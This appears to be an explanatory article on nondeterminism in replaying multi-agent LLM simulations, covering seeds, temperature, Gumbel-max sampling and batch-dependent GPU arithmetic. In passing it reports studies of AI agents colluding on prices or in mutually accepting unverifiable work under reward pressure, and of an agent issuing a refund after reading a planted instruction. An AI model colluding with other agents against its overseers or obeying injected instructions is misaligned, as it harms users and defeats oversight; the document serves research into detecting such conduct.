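# Nondeterminism and model drift as obstacles to replaying multi-agent LLM simulations

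## What replaying a multi-agent simulation requires

A multi-agent LLM simulation is a computer experiment in which several software agents interact in a shared setting, such as a market, a committee or a town, and a large language model (LLM) generates their decisions. Researchers use these simulations to study group behaviour that tests of a single model cannot show. For example, *Realistic threat perception drives intergroup conflict* (Abdurahman, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulation that put 25 agents in a virtual town, split them into two groups and logged three days of hostile acts between them. Safety researchers often ask whether agents that trade with one another, or check one another's work, begin to collude.

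A run is one execution of a simulation, from its starting state to its end. Its trajectory is the ordered record of its prompts, responses, actions and environment states. A researcher who finds something alarming in a run will usually want to reproduce it, but often cannot, because a second run with the same settings may produce a different trajectory. This is partly because of how a language model produces text and partly because of what an agent program does with that text.

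### From tokens to actions

A language model works on tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary, typically of tens or hundreds of thousands of entries. Given the tokens so far, the model computes a score, known as a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. A function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities:

p_i = exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

Here z_i is the logit of token i, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. A procedure called the decoder then picks one token and appends it to the text, and the model computes new logits for the next position. Generating a 150-token message takes 150 of these cycles.

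Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, work through a small case. A customer-support agent has four possible next tokens, each standing for an action: look up the order, escalate the case, ask for clarification, or deny the request. The logits are 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0, and softmax gives probabilities of 0.637, 0.202, 0.142 and 0.019. Greedy decoding, which always takes the token with the highest logit, looks up the order every time. A sampling decoder draws a pseudo-random number between 0 and 1 instead. A draw below 0.637 selects the lookup, a draw from there up to 0.839 selects escalation, and so on up the scale. More than a third of such draws lead to something other than the lookup. (A setting called temperature changes these odds, and a seed fixes the sequence of draws.)

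An agent program wraps the model in a second loop. It assembles a prompt from the agent's instructions, its memory and recent events. The model returns a response, the program parses the response into an action such as a bid or a database query, and the outcome of that action goes into the state from which the program builds the next prompt. Hydari and Iqbal write the loop as

S_r → Y_r → A_r → O_r → S_{r+1}

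where S_r is the agent's state at round r, Y_r the model's output, A_r the action and O_r the observation that comes back. One different token changes the context for the rest of the response, and a different response can change the action and every prompt after it. In an ordinary chat the difference may amount to wording. In the support example it decides whether a customer's case goes to escalation.

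### A marketplace as a sequence of states

The running example is an invented marketplace with 6 buyers and 4 sellers that lasts 20 rounds. The safety question is whether the sellers collude on price. In each round, every agent makes one model call to write a 150-token message containing a price and a remark. A matching program then pairs the highest bids with the lowest asks. The next round's prompts list the resulting trades, and the sellers' prompts also include one another's remarks. A run therefore takes 10 × 20 = 200 model calls and generates 200 × 150 = 30,000 tokens.

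The example resembles a published experiment. In *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions*, Agrawal, Teo and colleagues (2025) ran a market of 5 buyers and 5 sellers over 30 rounds. Sellers valued each lot at $80 and buyers at $100, so the competitive price was $90. They treated collusion as having two parts, which were coordination between sellers, whether open or tacit, and prices above the competitive level. The same definition works for the invented market.

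A computer handles such a market as a state that a program updates step by step. Let X_t stand for everything the program holds at step t: each agent's memory, the open bids and asks, the trades so far. Then

X_{t+1} = F(X_t, y_t, o_t, u_t, c_t, q_t)

where y_t stands for the model responses, o_t for tool results, u_t for random draws by the simulation's own code, c_t for clock readings and q_t for the order in which messages arrive. F is ordinary program code, which gives the same output whenever it gets the same inputs. If two runs start in the same state and receive the same five inputs at every step, they agree at step 1, hence at step 2, and so on to the end. Hydari and Iqbal make this argument for a single model call: two copies of a model with equal weights, equal context, equal arithmetic and an equal position in the random stream must produce the same token, and so begin the next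 position with equal contexts.

Model responses are the hardest of the five inputs to hold fixed. They depend on the sampler's draws, on arithmetic that can vary with the other requests a server is handling, and on a model that its provider may have changed since the first run. The other inputs can also make a replay diverge. Agrawal and colleagues noticed that first-round prices could affect a whole session, so they started each session with random bids between $80 and $85 and random asks between $95 and $100. Re-executing one of those sessions requires the same opening prices. Arrival order matters when two sellers ask the same price and the matching program fills the earlier message first. If ten model calls run at once, network delay can decide which seller makes the sale. The reporting checklist in *ODD+LLM* (2026) has separate entries for concurrency, for who acts when, and for how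 the output of one step enters the next. Clock readings matter because a new timestamp changes the prompt. The replay system in *The Log is the Agent* (2026) has a strict mode that rejects any step that reads the real time.

Hidden inputs can spoil a replay even when it involves no model. In *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation*, Liu and Lu (2026) took 71 failed executions from AppWorld, a benchmark in which agents write code to operate simulated everyday applications, and reran the recorded code unchanged. Only 42 matched the originals in printed output, database changes and test verdict. When Liu and Lu reset the random-number generator before every recorded interaction, 68 matched. Most of the mismatches in the first attempt occurred because the login code drew expiry times at random, which changed the printed text. When printed text was left out of the comparison, the gap between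 the two procedures shrank from 26 cases to 4. This smaller gap is reassuring for someone replaying fixed code, but less so for someone re-executing a live agent, which would have read the printed text and might have acted on it.

Matching a whole run is also difficult because it contains so many tokens. If, for illustration, each token had an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of coming out differently, all 30,000 tokens of a marketplace run would match in only about 5% of attempts.

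### Three goals of replay

A researcher who wants to reproduce a simulation may be trying to do any of three things. The first is re-execution, which means running the simulation again with fresh model calls in the hope of getting the same trajectory. The second is log replay, which reconstructs the run from recorded model and tool responses without making fresh model calls. Either method produces an exact replay if the resulting trajectory matches the original token for token. The third is to test whether many new runs reproduce the distribution of outcomes, such as the share of runs in which sellers collude, without trying to reproduce any individual run.

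Axtell, Axelrod and colleagues drew a similar distinction in 1996. They argued that researchers should test whether two models of the same phenomenon can produce the same results, and they proposed three standards, which *Testing replication for an agent-based model of market fragmentation and latency arbitrage* (2026) summarises. Numerical identity requires identical outputs from identical settings. Distributional equivalence requires the two sets of results to be statistically indistinguishable. Relational equivalence requires only the same qualitative link between inputs and outputs, such as prices that rise when sellers can talk. Models with random components generally can't achieve numerical identity unless they share nearly the same code, including random-number generators and seeds.

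Researchers who accept a replay that isn't identical token for token have to specify what should match. Khatchadourian (2026), in *Replayable Financial Agents*, analysed records of one model that had handled 50 synthetic data problems three times each. Across the three trials, the model reached the same final decision on 84% of the problems but called the same tools in the same order on only 26%. On one problem, it decided to quarantine a faulty record in all three trials, but only in the first did it call the tool that escalates the problem to a human. A safety evaluator might well care more about whether the model escalated the problem than about whether its final decision was the same.

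A matching re-execution can show that the stated model, settings and code are enough to produce the trajectory. Log replay cannot show this, because it returns whatever responses are in the log, even if they have been altered. Re-execution that reliably matches is also the cleanest way to test a change to the simulation, because any difference in the trajectory must then come from the change. Many investigations, though, only need to reconstruct what happened in the original run.

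One use of replay is to find where a harmful act began. Suppose all four sellers ask the same high price in round 12. The messages that name the price are easy to find, but the sellers may have decided on it in round 7. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) describes a support agent that reads a message containing a planted instruction, decides on a refund, and then issues it. The call that issues the refund only carries out the decision from the previous step. Asking another language model to identify the responsible step from the transcript works badly, with a best accuracy of about 14% on the benchmark Shah cites. Shah's method rebuilds the exact state before a step, has the model decide again from there many times, and measures how often the bad outcome recurs. The responsible step is the last one at which deciding again measurably changes the outcome. Rebuilding the state requires log replay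 or a matching re-execution, and everything after it consists of fresh calls. Shah validated the method on small artificial models with known causes, so it is unclear how well it would work on a run of 200 calls.

If a fix changes what an agent reads, log replay alone can't test it, because the log holds no response to the new prompt. Chawla and Koul (2026), in *Chronicle*, therefore replay part of a recorded run from the log and execute the rest live with the new code. In one of their six incidents, an agent sold 1,000 shares, worth about $190,000, on a request worth about $1,000. When they replayed the model's faulty order with a corrected trading tool, the tool blocked the sale. Their test cases used deterministic stand-ins for the model, which is adequate for checking a tool but doesn't show how a real model would have continued.

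To learn how the agents themselves respond to a change, a researcher can save a run at the point of interest and continue it under different conditions. Cahyono (2026), in *Sticky Collusion*, did this with pairs of agents that verified each other's work. The agents could not satisfy the verification rule, and the reward favoured acceptance. An episode counted as collusive when both agents accepted the work anyway. Cahyono saved 45 histories just after collusion had formed and resumed each one with a single factor changed. When the agents learned that the reward had stopped, collusion continued in 56%, 100% and 97% of episodes for the three models. When Cahyono wiped both agents' memories, it fell to zero. The conditions share the same histories, so differences in how collusion formed cannot explain this result. Random variation in the new model calls still could, so one continuation of one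 history would prove little. The design also gave no usable test in two pilot markets, where fresh agents had no competitive default and Cahyono could not separate persistent collusion from inertia. Anyone applying the design to the marketplace of 6 buyers and 4 sellers would first have to establish how the sellers price when nothing pushes them to collude.

A general claim, such as "sellers charge more when they can talk to each other", needs evidence from many runs, and replaying one run exactly adds none. Agrawal and colleagues ran 10 sessions with seller messages and 10 without. The average trade price was $90.52 with messages and $87.71 without, but the 95% intervals overlap, so comparing one session of each kind could easily have shown the opposite. The pricing experiments in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) also used 10 runs for each market size. Sustained collusion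 took an average of 195 rounds with two sellers, 208 with three and 542 with four, and it never appeared within 1,000 rounds with five. However, *Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?* (2025), a critical review of LLM-based social simulations, found that most relied on a single run. In *From the Fluency Fallacy to the Micro-to-Macro Validity Gap*, Taillandier, Zucker and colleagues (2026) include patterns that stay stable across seeds among the minimum requirements even for exploratory work.

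### Sources of divergence and their controls

Two runs of the marketplace can part for several reasons, and each reason calls for its own control.

| Source of divergence | Control |
|---|---|
| Random sampling of tokens | Fixed seeds, or greedy decoding |
| Arithmetic that depends on server load | Deterministic inference |
| Unannounced changes to a hosted model | Pinned versions, or locally held weights |
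| Random draws and clock readings in the simulation's code | Seeded generators and a simulated or recorded clock |
| Tools that return changing data | Frozen data or recorded responses |
| Message order | A fixed schedule of turns |
| Interaction that turns a small difference into a different outcome | Recorded responses to recover one run; repeated runs to measure the spread |

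## Random sampling, temperature and seeds

Sampling is the one source of divergence that researchers usually introduce on purpose. They can remove it with greedy decoding or make it repeatable with a seed. Either method reproduces a token only if the model's scores are the same, or nearly the same, in both runs.

### Temperature and greedy decoding

Temperature is a number, T, by which the decoder divides every logit before applying softmax:

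p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

Suppose a seller in the marketplace is about to write its asking price, and the only likely tokens are "94", with a logit of 2.0, and "95", with a logit of 1.9. Dividing the logits by a temperature T below 1 widens the 0.1 gap between them.

| Temperature | Gap after division | Probability of "94" | Probability of "95" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.525 | 0.475 |
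| 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.622 | 0.378 |
| 0.01 | 10 | 0.99995 | 0.00005 |

At a temperature of 0.2, this seller would still ask $95 over a third of the time, because a low temperature leaves close choices fairly open. Temperature has a much larger effect when the logits are further apart. In the support-agent example from Hydari and Iqbal, the top logit leads by 1.15. Lowering T from 1 to 0.5 raises the probability of an order lookup from 64% to 87%, and raising T to 2 cuts it to 45%.

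As T approaches 0, the probability of the top token approaches 1, and this limit is greedy decoding. The formula would divide by zero at T = 0, so software that accepts a temperature of 0 generally switches to greedy decoding. If two tokens tie for the highest probability, the limit of the formula would split the probability evenly between them, but greedy software typically takes the one that comes first in the vocabulary, which keeps the output repeatable.

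Greedy decoding uses no random numbers and so needs no seed. However, it can produce repetitive text. In a simulation, it also gives only one trajectory for each starting state, so an evaluator cannot use it to estimate how often sellers would collude at the temperature at which people normally run such agents. Sellers with identical prompts would also set identical prices, which an evaluator could mistake for coordination.

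### Seeds and sampling boundaries

A pseudo-random number generator is a deterministic algorithm whose output looks random. The seed sets its starting state, and the same seed always gives the same numbers in the same order. The sampler in the support-agent example uses inverse-transform sampling, which gives each token its own stretch of the range from 0 to 1. For the seller at T = 1, the boundary between "94" and "95" lies at 0.525, so a draw of 0.31 gives $94 whenever the probabilities are the same.

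Hydari and Iqbal provide a script that demonstrates exact replay with two separately loaded copies of GPT-2, a small language model from 2019. Each copy has its own random number generator, set to the same seed, and samples from the 50 most likely tokens at a temperature of 0.8. On an ordinary processor with matching software versions, the two copies should produce identical text. Shah observed exact replay from a local model that handled a single stream of requests with a fixed seed, but gave no figures.

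On a shared server, the probabilities may shift slightly between runs because the arithmetic can depend on the server's load. Suppose the gap between the seller's two logits falls from 0.1 to 0.099. The boundary then moves from 0.52498 to 0.52473, and a draw between these two numbers gives "94" in the first run and "95" in the second. Only about 1 draw in 4,000 falls there, so a shift of this size will rarely change the token if both runs use the same seed. When it does, the runs can diverge from that token on.

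Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *DiFR*, measured how often a shared seed leads to the same token. They wanted to let customers check that a provider is running the model it advertises. They generated up to 512 tokens for each of 2,000 prompts, using a known seed and a temperature of 1. They limited sampling to tokens that passed two common filters: top-k, set to keep the 50 most likely tokens, and top-p, set to keep the smallest set of top tokens that held 95% of the probability. They then fed the finished text through a reference copy of the model and computed which token that copy would have sampled at each position.

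| Model | Same seed, same set-up | Same seed, other hardware or software | Different seed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 99% | 99% | 76% |
| Qwen3-8B | 99% | 99% | 79% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 100% (rounded) | 95–98% | 85% |

Even with a different seed, at least three-quarters of the tokens match, presumably because one token is almost certain at most positions. Llama's 99% match rate with the same seed should therefore be compared with its 76% rate with different seeds. By this measure, fixing the seed removes nearly all of the disagreement that sampling causes.

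These rates are a weaker guide to re-executing a simulation. The reference copy always read the original text, so a mismatch at one position never changed the context at the next, as it would in a live run. If each token matched with 99% probability, independently of the others, only 22% of the marketplace's 150-token messages would match in full, and a run of 200 such messages would practically never match. Two live runs on identical equipment might match more often than this, because the reference copy processed each text in one pass instead of token by token, which can slightly change the arithmetic.

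### A separate random stream for each agent

Many simulations use one random number generator for everything, which can make runs hard to replay or compare even when the arithmetic is repeatable. Suppose every token takes one draw. In round 1 of the marketplace, the first buyer's message uses draws 1 to 150 and the second buyer's message starts at draw 151. A researcher then rewords the first buyer's instructions and reruns the simulation with the same seed. If the first buyer's message is now one token longer, the second buyer's message starts at draw 152, and each of its tokens gets the draw that previously went to the next token. The message may change even though its prompt has not, and the same is true of every later message in the run. The researcher can't tell which differences come from the new instructions and which from the misaligned draws. If the agents' model calls run at the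 same time, the draws can become misaligned without any edit, because the calls may reach the generator in a different order.

Modellers of infectious disease have the same problem. Klein, Abeysuriya and colleagues (2024), in *Noise-free comparison of stochastic agent-based simulations using common random numbers*, point out that a purely beneficial change, such as introducing a vaccine, can appear to increase disease because the simulations with and without the change use their random numbers for different purposes. They give each kind of decision its own named random number generator. The program hashes the name into a number and adds it to the run's seed. At each time step the generator jumps to a predetermined new position, and each agent reads the number in its own slot. In some applications this cut the number of simulations needed for a given precision more than tenfold.

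The equivalent for language-model agents is to derive a new seed for every model call from the run, the agent and the call number. The program might hash the text "run 17, seller 3, round 12, attempt 1" and use the result as the seed. An extra token in one buyer's message then shifts only the later random draws within that message. vLLM, a widely used open-source inference engine, supports this method because it accepts a separate seed with each request.

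A few details can undo the benefit:

- The hash has to be stable. Python's built-in hash function gives different values for the same text in different processes by default, so a standard function such as SHA-256 is safer.
- The attempt number matters because a retry with the same prompt and the same seed is likely to return the same malformed response.
- Agents should have permanent names, so that adding a seventh buyer doesn't renumber the sellers.
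- The simulation's own draws, such as opening prices, need their own streams. If the matching program breaks ties at random, it can compute the result from one number drawn for each of the two sellers, as Klein and colleagues do for pairs of people who might infect each other. The arrival of a third seller then leaves the result unchanged.

Separate seeds keep the random draws aligned between runs, but the prompts can still differ. Once the first buyer bids differently, the other agents read about different trades, and their token probabilities change. How much of the original run is reproduced after that depends partly on the sampler.

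### Gumbel-max sampling and shared noise

Inverse-transform sampling works poorly when probabilities change, because changing one token's probability moves the boundaries of the tokens after it. Suppose a seller would ask $93, $94 or $95 with probabilities 0.30, 0.40 and 0.30, and the draw is 0.32. This falls just past the first boundary, so the seller asks $94. A change to the prompt then shifts the probabilities to 0.35, 0.50 and 0.15. The same draw now gives $93, even though the probability of $94 rose more than that of $93.

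Gumbel-max sampling avoids this by giving every token in the vocabulary its own noise value. The sampler picks the token with the largest sum

log p_i + g_i, where g_i = −log(−log u_i)

and each u_i is a separate random number between 0 and 1. Noise of this shape, known as Gumbel noise, has the convenient property that each token wins with probability exactly p_i, so the method doesn't change how often the model gives any particular response. Adding T × g_i to the logits and taking the maximum gives the same token.

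If the seller's logits are 2.0 for "94" and 1.9 for "95", with T = 1 and noise values of 0.2 and 0.5, the sums are 2.2 and 2.4, so the seller asks $95. If an altered prompt raises the first logit to 2.1 and the noise stays the same, the sums are 2.3 and 2.4 and the seller still asks $95. The price changes only when the logit for "94" exceeds the logit for "95" by more than 0.3. If the second run drew fresh noise, its answer would differ from the first about half the time, even with an unchanged prompt.

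Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2024) used this method in *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models* to examine what a model would have written if an earlier token had been different. They rely on counterfactual stability, which means that, with the noise fixed, another token can replace the original choice only if its probability has grown by a larger factor than the original token's. In the three-price example, the probability of $94 grows by a factor of 1.25 and that of $93 by 1.17, so Gumbel-max sampling would have kept $94.

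Chatzi and colleagues tested how close altered text stays to the original. They took responses to 2,000 prompts, generated by two models with about 8 billion parameters each, replaced one token in each response, and regenerated the rest, once with the original noise and once with fresh noise. For both models, reusing the noise gave text that was closer to the original but not identical. In one example, a model wrote a story about a Captain Lyra, who loses her crew and her family. When they changed her name to Maeve and kept the noise, the story began in the same way but ended with the captain reunited with her lost love. Because the noise was the same, the new ending must come from how the name changed the model's probabilities. A researcher would still need to repeat the comparison with other noise before concluding that the name generally leads to happier endings.

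If a researcher edits token 40 of a message and restarts the generator from the original seed, token 41 gets the noise that belonged to token 1. Chatzi and colleagues therefore store the generator's state at every token, which takes far less space than storing a noise value for every entry in the vocabulary. If nobody stored the noise, *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (2024) offers an algorithm that infers noise values consistent with the observed text. Many sets of values can fit the same text, so the algorithm gives a sample of possible alternatives instead of a single one. It also requires the model's token probabilities.

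Different models can also share noise if they have the same vocabulary. Corvelo Benz, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025) ran such models with the same seed in *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation*, and needed up to 75% fewer samples to compare them on standard benchmarks. Their method is simplest to use with software that already uses Gumbel-max sampling, such as PyTorch's default sampler and vLLM. Some software built on Hugging Face's libraries uses inverse-transform sampling instead, so the same seed can give different tokens when a simulation moves from one program to another.

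Shared noise is tied to positions in the text, so if an altered message gains a word, the later words no longer get the same noise. Top-k and top-p filters remove the guarantee of stability, although Chatzi and colleagues still found closer matches with them. *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (2025) notes that noise inferred from a token always raises the probability of seeing that token again, even when its meaning has changed. If "A" meant "hold the price" in the original prompt and means "cut the price" in the altered one, shared noise still favours "A". Shah considered using shared random numbers to isolate the direct effect of a single step but left it for later work, because it is hard to do once the agents' contexts have diverged.

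### What hosted models offer

All of this requires control over the sampler, and customers of a hosted model have only as much control as the provider allows. OpenAI introduced a seed setting for two models in November 2023. It promised only "(mostly) consistent outputs" in *How to make your completions outputs consistent with the new seed parameter* (2023), a guide it has since archived. Microsoft, which sells access to OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud service, still describes the seed as a preview feature. In its documentation, Microsoft promises a "best effort" and says that determinism isn't guaranteed. It also warns that a higher limit on response length generally makes responses less deterministic, which is a problem for agents that write long messages.

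It is unclear whether OpenAI will keep supporting the seed parameter. Users in the forum thread *Is the seed parameter getting deprecated?* report that the documentation for Chat Completions, one of OpenAI's two main interfaces, marks the parameter as deprecated. In another thread, *Seed parameter use in 4.1 (and reasoning models too?)*, a user says that the seed works with GPT-4.1 only through Chat Completions. If so, new projects using GPT-4.1 must choose between the seed and the newer Responses interface, which OpenAI's *Create chat completion* reference page recommends for new projects.

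Temperature is no longer a universal setting. OpenAI's reference page says that the available parameters can differ by model, and Shah notes that current frontier models may not accept a temperature. *OpenAI Chat Completions API Reference*, a set of third-party notes last checked in March 2026, gives the most specific list, naming o1, o3, o4-mini and GPT-5 as models that don't support it. The notes are self-rated as medium reliability and predate the GPT-6.2 models that OpenAI now recommends, so researchers should check the exact model they plan to use. One forum user suggests setting top-p to 0.000001 instead. This leaves only the top-ranked token to sample from, which amounts to greedy decoding, but it works only if the model accepts a top-p setting.

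A hosted seed is therefore worth testing before a study depends on it. A researcher can send one typical agent prompt many times with the same seed, at the full message length, and count how many responses match. The result holds only for the model version that the name pointed to during the test. OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026) states that the version behind one such name, chat-latest, will change regularly.

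## Arithmetic differences caused by batching on inference servers

Seeds and greedy decoding can fail to reproduce a run on a server that handles many requests at once. Even with the same weights, prompt and software, the logits may differ between runs because rounding varies with how the server groups requests into batches.

### From a rounding error to a different token

Computers store a model's numbers in floating-point format, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits, so the result of every addition is rounded to fit. Suppose a format keeps three significant digits and a program adds 1,230, 4, 4 and 4. If it works from left to right, 1,230 + 4 gives 1,234, which rounds back to 1,230. The other two 4s are lost in the same way, and the total is 1,230. If the program adds the numbers in pairs, the first pair gives 1,230 and the second gives 8, for a total of 1,238, which rounds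 to 1,240. Floating-point addition is therefore not associative, meaning that the total can depend on how the numbers are grouped.

Higher precision makes rounding errors smaller but doesn't remove them. In Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), Horace He added eight numbers in Python's standard high-precision format in 10,000 random orders and got 102 different totals. Language models commonly run in BF16, a 16-bit format that keeps only two or three significant decimal digits.

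The order of addition depends on how a graphics processing unit (GPU) divides its work. A GPU has many cores, and small programs called kernels spread each operation across them. *CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a kernel that sums rows of four numbers on two cores. When the kernel gets a single row, it gives half to each core so that neither is idle, then adds the two subtotals. When it gets four rows, each core can add whole rows from left to right. If every sum is rounded to three significant digits, a row of 1,230, 4, 4 and 4 totals 1,240 when it arrives alone and 1,230 when it arrives with three others.

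The number of rows changes constantly on an inference server, which computes the next token for a batch of requests together. New requests can join the batch and finished ones can leave between any two tokens. A seller's message in the marketplace might share its batch with nine other requests at one token and four at the next. The kernels then add the same numbers in a different order, and the resulting small differences pass through the model's layers to the logits.

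Under greedy decoding, a shift in the logits changes the token only if it exceeds the top-two margin, the gap between the highest and second-highest logits. The seller in the earlier example had logits of 2.0 for "94" and 1.9 for "95". If a different batch lowers the first by 0.01 and raises the second by 0.01, the margin falls from 0.1 to 0.08 and the seller still asks $94. If the margin had started at 0.01, the same shifts would make the seller ask $95.

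In *Beyond Reproducibility*, Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026) measured how much token probabilities vary between runs of the same question. They gave 10 exam questions to four open models with 8 to 12 billion parameters. They ran each question 50 times alongside other randomly chosen questions, and compared the probabilities up to the point where the texts first diverged. Among the ten most likely tokens at each position, about 90% had probabilities that varied by less than 0.01 percentage points, and about 1% had probabilities that varied by as much as 5 points.

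The logits shifted by similar amounts at all probabilities, but softmax converts these shifts into larger changes for middling probabilities than for those near 0 or 1. If only two tokens are plausible, a small change Δ in the gap between their logits changes the first token's probability, p, by about p(1 − p)Δ. With Δ = 0.02, a probability of 0.5 moves by half a percentage point, while a probability of 0.99 moves by only 0.02 points. Most tokens have one almost certain candidate, so the shifts barely affect them, but they may change an agent's choice between two similar prices. Fu and colleagues suggest that researchers could estimate how sensitive a text is to these shifts by recording its token probabilities once, instead of generating it many times, but they did not test such estimates.

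### Thread timing and batch size

An older explanation attributes these differences to the timing of parallel threads. If many cores each add a subtotal to a shared total as soon as they finish, their finishing times determine the order of addition. GPUs have an operation that works this way, the atomic add, and a kernel that uses it can give different results for identical inputs.

Thinking Machines Lab multiplied the same two matrices 1,000 times on a GPU, and every product matched the first bit for bit. The kernels that compute logits from a prompt typically contain no atomic adds, because a large batch gives each core whole sums to compute, and a kernel that splits a sum can combine the subtotals in a fixed order. The computation is therefore usually repeatable for a fixed batch.

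In a second test, Thinking Machines Lab changed the batch size by multiplying one row of numbers by a matrix, first alone and then as the first of 2,048 rows. The two results for that row differed by up to 1,669, which is small given that the terms in each sum had a combined size of about two billion. More importantly, rerunning the script on the same GPU and software should produce the same discrepancy, which wouldn't happen if random timing were responsible.

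The server is deterministic given the full list of requests and their grouping. A customer who sends only one of those requests sees varying results because the other requests vary. Fu and colleagues still mention thread scheduling as a possible cause, but their experiment can't distinguish its effect from that of batching, since the random companion questions presumably differed in length from run to run.

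Renting a private server removes other people's requests, but the simulation's own calls still form batches. If all ten marketplace agents call the model at the start of a round and one call arrives slightly late, the server may begin with a batch of nine and process some tokens with different arithmetic than in the original run.

### How often texts diverge

Thinking Machines Lab gave Qwen3-235B-A22B-Instruct-2507, a large open model, the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0, generating 1,000 tokens each time. The completions included 80 distinct texts, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. At token 103, 992 completions began giving Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". Most of the variety came from later splits. With batch-invariant kernels, which add numbers in the same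 order regardless of the batch, all 1,000 completions were identical. This is strong evidence that batching caused the differences in this set-up.

In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test with more varied prompts. They had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct generate 512 tokens for each of 350 requests from ShareGPT, a collection of chatbot conversations. They first ran the requests one at a time to get reference texts, then reran them with batching at a load of 6 requests a second. For most of the 80 requests they plotted, hundreds of opening tokens matched the reference, and some texts matched in full. After the first mismatch, however, the texts diverged quickly, and most had almost no matching tokens before the second mismatch.

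That last result may overstate how much the meaning changed. Gond and colleagues compared tokens position by position, so one extra word would misalign all the later text even if it made the same points.

Further results from Gond and colleagues allow a rough estimate of how often a token flips. Their serving system, also called LLM-42, checks new tokens against a reference computation and rolls the text back when it finds a mismatch. The next table gives the number of generated tokens per rollback, except in the last row, where the rate is inferred from the share of tokens the system had to regenerate, which was 6.81% when it checked 32 tokens at a time. The final column applies each rate to a marketplace message, assuming that mismatches are independent.

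| Workload | Tokens per mismatch | Chance that a 150-token message matches in full |
|---|---|---|
| ShareGPT conversations, all available at the start | about 8,500 | 98% |
| Artificial prompts of 1,024 tokens with 512-token responses, all available at the start | about 1,400 | 90% |
| Scientific papers from ArXiv, all available at the start | about 240 | 54% |
| ShareGPT conversations, arriving at 12 a second | about 235 | 53% |

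Even at the lowest of these rates, all 200 messages of a marketplace run would match only about 3% of the time. At the higher rates, a complete match would practically never happen. Another artificial workload, with 512-token prompts and 256-token responses, had no rollbacks in about a million tokens, so the rate depends heavily on the circumstances. Longer prompts alone don't explain the pattern, since one workload with 2,048-token prompts had only 4 rollbacks in about two million tokens.

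Based on the two ShareGPT rows, an uneven load seems to have a large effect. Gond and colleagues attribute the difference to batch sizes, which stay steadier when all the requests are available at the start. These rates are only a guide to what two live runs would do, because the reference computation uses a different batch shape from ordinary generation and mismatches cluster in certain requests instead of occurring independently.

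### Precision, hardware and mixture-of-experts models

Higher precision makes flips rarer, but the order of addition still affects the result. Fu and colleagues cite earlier work in which 32-bit arithmetic gave more stable results than either of the common 16-bit formats. Storing the model's parameters in 32 bits doubles the memory they need, and calculating in 32 bits takes more compute.

Fu and colleagues found nearly the same amount of variation on three Nvidia GPUs and Huawei's Ascend 910, and across four sizes of Google's Gemma 3, from 270 million to 12 billion parameters. Larger batches gave more variation on every GPU. Each comparison was between runs on the same type of GPU, so the results don't show whether a run on one type would match a run on another. Every test used BF16 and ran on a single GPU.

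Using several GPUs adds another sum. Under tensor parallelism, each GPU computes part of every large matrix multiplication, and an operation called all-reduce adds the parts together. With two GPUs the order doesn't matter, because a + b equals b + a even in floating point, but with four, the way the numbers are grouped can change the result. Gond and colleagues classify the common ring version of all-reduce as dependent on a token's position in the batch, so moving a request within a batch of fixed size can change its result. A version that adds in a fixed tree avoids this. Changing the number of GPUs can still change the result, because it divides the original sums differently.

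In mixture-of-experts models, rounding differences can also change which weights process a token. A small routing network sends each token to a few of many specialised subnetworks, known as experts. If two experts have almost equal scores, a rounding difference can swap one for the other. The batch also determines how many tokens each expert receives, and so the shape of its matrix multiplications. In the seed-matching tests by Karvonen and colleagues, the one mixture-of-experts model matched less often than the two ordinary models when the hardware or software changed. That is consistent with a routing effect, but a comparison of so few models can't isolate it. The Feynman experiment also used a mixture-of-experts model and had no ordinary model for comparison.

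### Batch-invariant kernels

A researcher can avoid these differences by sending one request at a time. Gond and colleagues reject this for commercial servers because it wastes most of the GPU's capacity, but it can suit a small simulation. In one of their tests, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct generated 845 tokens a second across 10 simultaneous requests, or about 85 per request. At that speed, generating the 30,000 tokens of a marketplace run one message at a time would take about six minutes, excluding the time spent processing prompts. A researcher who needs hundreds of runs, or a larger model, will usually want batching.

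Batch invariance means that a request's result doesn't depend on which other requests share its batch or how many there are. Batch-invariant kernels add the numbers for each request in one fixed order. Thinking Machines Lab had to replace the kernels for three kinds of operation because they involve long sums.

Normalisation is the simplest operation to make batch-invariant. It rescales the list of numbers that represents a token, using the average of their squares. A batch-invariant kernel always processes each token's whole list on one core, so the order of addition never changes. This leaves some cores idle when the batch is small. An ordinary kernel would use those cores by splitting the sums, which would change the order.

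Each number in the output of a matrix multiplication is a long sum. Kernels usually divide the output into rectangular tiles and assign each tile to one core. An output of 1,024 by 1,024 numbers makes only 64 tiles of 128 by 128, too few to occupy a large GPU. Standard software therefore splits each sum across cores, a technique called split-K, and may also switch to different hardware instructions for small batches. Thinking Machines Lab instead compiled one configuration for every shape, and reported that matrix multiplication was about 20% slower than with Nvidia's cuBLAS library.

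Attention is the hardest case. To process a token, the model computes a weighted sum over stored data, called the KV cache, for every earlier token. During generation, each request contributes only one new token, so kernels often have to split the sum to keep the GPU busy. With 1,000 earlier tokens and four cores, a standard kernel might give each core 250 tokens, but it might use a different number of pieces under a different load. Thinking Machines Lab instead fixed the size of the pieces. With a size of 256, the 1,000 tokens always form three pieces of 256 and one of 232.

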